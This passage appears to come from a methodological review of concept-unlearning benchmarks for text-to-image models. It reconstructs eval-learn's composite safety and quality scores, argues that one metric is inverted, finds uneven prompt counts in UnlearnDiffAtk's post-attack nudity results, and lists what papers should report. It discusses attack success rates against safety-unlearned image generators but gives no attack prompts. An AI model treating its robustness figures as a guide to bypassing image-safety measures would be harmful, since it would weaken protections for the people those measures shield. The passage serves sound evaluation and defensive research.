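S stands for safety and Q for image quality. The leaderboard publishes one version of the score with α = 0.6, which favours safety, and one with α = 0.4, which favours quality, then ranks the methods by the average of the two. SSD is first with α = 0.6 and MACE with α = 0.4. When α drops from 0.6 to 0.4, SAFREE rises from seventh to fourth, and Concept Ablation from last to ninth.

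The leaderboard doesn't publish S and Q, but readers can recover them from the two versions:

S = 3 · BenchScore(0.6) − 2 · BenchScore(0.4)

Q = 3 · BenchScore(0.4) − 2 · BenchScore(0.6)

TraSCE has the highest safety score (S = 0.93) of the twelve methods and the lowest quality score (Q = 0.05), so its rank depends on how the two are weighted. SSD ranks first overall but eighth on quality.

The recovered values also show how the team must have calculated S and Q. Each is the average of four scores, rescaled so that the best method in the table gets 1 and the worst gets 0. Q uses FID, the CLIP score, TIFA and one half of UA-IRA. S uses the three attack rates and the other half of UA-IRA. This calculation reproduces all 24 published BenchScores to within 0.0001.

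One of the eight scores seems to be inverted. eval-learn's *UA-IRA* defines the measure as the average of two rates, and higher is better for both. UA, or unlearning accuracy, is the share of pictures from target prompts in which CLIP doesn't find the target. IRA is the share of pictures from retain prompts in which CLIP finds the retained concept. SLD and CoGFD have the same IRA, so SLD's higher UA-IRA score (0.75, against 0.50 for CoGFD) must come from a UA that is 50 points higher. Yet S gives CoGFD the maximum score for UA and SLD only 0.29.

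Either S rewards methods that leave the target in the picture, or the UA-IRA column is reversed. The abbreviation may have caused the confusion, because eval-learn's *Unlearning Benchmark for Text-to-Image Models*, the page for an earlier version of the software, explains UA-IRA in terms of "unsafe concept alignment", for which lower would be better. The error is more likely in S, because CoGFD and Concept Ablation fail most often on the MMA-Diffusion prompts and also have some of the lowest UA scores, as expected under the current definition.

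Reversing UA in the calculation of S changes the leader.

| Method | Rank, α = 0.6 | Rank, α = 0.4 | Published overall rank | Overall rank with UA reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| MACE | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| SLD | 3 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| UCE | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SAFREE | 7 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| ESD | 8 | 10 | 9 | 7 |
| Concept Ablation | 12 | 9 | 10 | 12 |
| TraSCE | 9 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Concept Steerers | 11 | 12 | 12 | 9 |

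SLD's corrected lead over MACE is tiny, at 0.825 to 0.822, and one more successful attack on SLD would reverse it.

Another problem is that each method's BenchScore depends on which others are listed, because the calculation scales each score against the best and worst methods in the table. Removing ESD, TraSCE and Concept Steerers would put SSD third, behind MACE and UCE, without any retesting. When included, those three methods' very poor pictures make SSD's mediocre ones look good by comparison. Fixed reference points, such as the unmodified model's scores, would prevent this. Publishing the separate scores without a composite would be even better, since users differ in how much they value safety and quality.

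### Other benchmarks and leaderboards

The UnlearnDiffAtk leaderboard, hosted on Hugging Face as Intel's *UnlearnDiffAtk-Benchmark*, reports each model's ASR before and after an attack tailored to it. Developers ask for a test by email or on GitHub, and the maintainers run it. The targets are nudity, Van Gogh's style and four objects. The maintainers also developed AdvUnlearn, which depicts nudity for 21% of prompts under attack, compared with 75% to 86% for MACE, ESD, UCE and SAFREE. Three methods have even lower rates but much worse FIDs.

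Even here, the methods don't all seem to have been tested on the same number of prompts. Most of the nudity results fit the usual total of 142 prompts, but the post-attack rates for SAFREE, RECE and MACE fit 118 instead.

| Method | ASR after the attack | Matching fraction |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 76.05% | 108 of 142 |
| UCE | 79.58% | 113 of 142 |
| SAFREE | 85.59% | 101 of 118 |
| RECE | 75.42% | 89 of 118 |
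| MACE | 74.57% | 88 of 118 |

For Van Gogh, the same three methods have rates that fit 41 prompts, but the usual list has 50. The missing prompts could change the methods' ranking. With all 142 nudity prompts, RECE's rate could be anywhere from 63% to 80%, so the leaderboard can't show whether RECE is more robust than ESD. Before the attack, the rates for SAFREE and RECE fit 142 prompts, so something must have shortened the list for the attack. Results in the VisualErase paper also fit 118 cases, which suggests that the cause is in shared code or a shared file.

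For the UnlearnCanvas leaderboard, developers send their unlearned weights to Zhang and colleagues, who run the test. This arrangement doesn't suit methods that work during sampling. In August 2026 the leaderboard still listed five methods, although the UnlearnCanvas paper compares nine, and it still described automatic testing as a future plan. By June 2025, nobody had changed the submission code in OPTML-Group's *UnlearnCanvas-Benchmark* for over a year. The UnlearnDiffAtk leaderboard was slightly more up to date, since its maintainers added SAFREE, which came out in October 2024.

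Researchers run the Holistic Unlearning Benchmark's tests themselves. Moon and colleagues publish the full list of 33 concepts and the exact instructions they gave a language model to write the prompts. Other labs can use those instructions to write similar prompts for a new concept, but they need the original prompt files to repeat a published result. Mansi and colleagues criticise this benchmark and UnlearnCanvas because adding a new kind of method requires changing the core code. This is inconvenient, but a fixed set of prompts and scripts is easier to repeat than software that generates new prompts for each lab.

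*JailbreakDiffBench* (2025) tests both image generators and the filters that services put on prompts and pictures. It promises to release all its human-labelled prompts and its evaluation protocols. Such labels would also be useful for unlearning tests, because they can show whether a prompt list contains requests unrelated to the target concept.

| Benchmark | Who runs the test | What stays the same for every method | What other labs can get |
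|---|---|---|---|
| eval-unlearn | Maintainers for the leaderboard, or any lab | Base model (except for SLD), I2P prompts, default settings | Software and overall scores |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | Maintainers, on request | Attack, source prompts (apart from the gaps above), captions for FID | Attack code, source prompts and overall scores |
| UnlearnCanvas | Maintainers, from submitted weights | Styles, objects and classifiers | Images, code and overall scores |
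| Holistic Unlearning Benchmark | Any lab | Concepts and prompts | Concept list and instructions for writing prompts |
| JailbreakDiffBench | Any lab | Human-labelled prompts and protocols | Prompts and protocols, according to its paper |

For a developer choosing a method today, the UnlearnDiffAtk leaderboard is probably the most informative of the three about resistance to attack, despite its uneven prompt counts, because its tests are much larger than eval-unlearn's and attack each model directly. eval-unlearn is more useful as software for a lab that sets its own sample sizes and shares its prompt files.

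### What a paper should report

Most of the problems in published unlearning results would be easy to find, and some would disappear, if papers reported a few more details. The table lists these details, with example entries for an invented test of a new method on the public P4D prompts.

| Item | Example entry | Problem it would have exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt file | P4D nudity prompts, version of 27 May 2024, 151 prompts, hash beginning 7b1e | Substitute Ring-A-Bell prompts reported under the original name |
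| Prompts attempted and scored | 151 attempted, 149 scored, 2 lost when the program crashed | P4D results based on 147 prompts instead of 151 |
| Seeds | Image seed 42 for every prompt, training seed 0, no prompt search | Different Ring-A-Bell prompts from the same source file |
| Base model and settings | Stable Diffusion v1.4, 50 sampling steps, guidance scale 7.5 | SAFREE's filter covering different shares of the sampling process |
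| Detector and threshold | NudeNet 3.4.2, four exposed body parts (listed in the results file), threshold 0.45 | "NudeNet, threshold 0.45" giving different results in three papers |
| Result | New method: 14 of 149 (9.4%). Unmodified model: 147 of 149 (98.7%) | Weak prompts that make every method look good |
| Outcome for each prompt | A file with 151 rows, each marked 1, 0 or "not scored" | Rankings that rest on two or three pictures |
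| Source of each baseline | ESD re-run from released weights, with their hash. SAFREE copied from its own paper and left out of the ranking | RECE's copied results appearing beside new ones |

Papers should report both the number of prompts attempted and the number scored, because the missing prompts might all be failures. In the example, the new method's rate on all 151 prompts is between 9.3% (14 of 151) and 10.6% (16 of 151). If a rival method scored 10.0%, the paper couldn't claim a lead over it.

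When a program generates the attack prompts, the first row should list the source prompt file and the finished attack prompt file, each with its own hash, and the seeds row should include the search seed.

Most of this takes little extra work. eval-learn's rules for new metrics already require both counts and a score for each picture, and the program saves the full configuration with every run. Its maintainers would mainly need to add a hash of the prompt file and publish the detailed reports next to the leaderboard. But the program discards each picture after scoring it, so a lab that wants to try a second detector later has to change the code or generate the pictures again.
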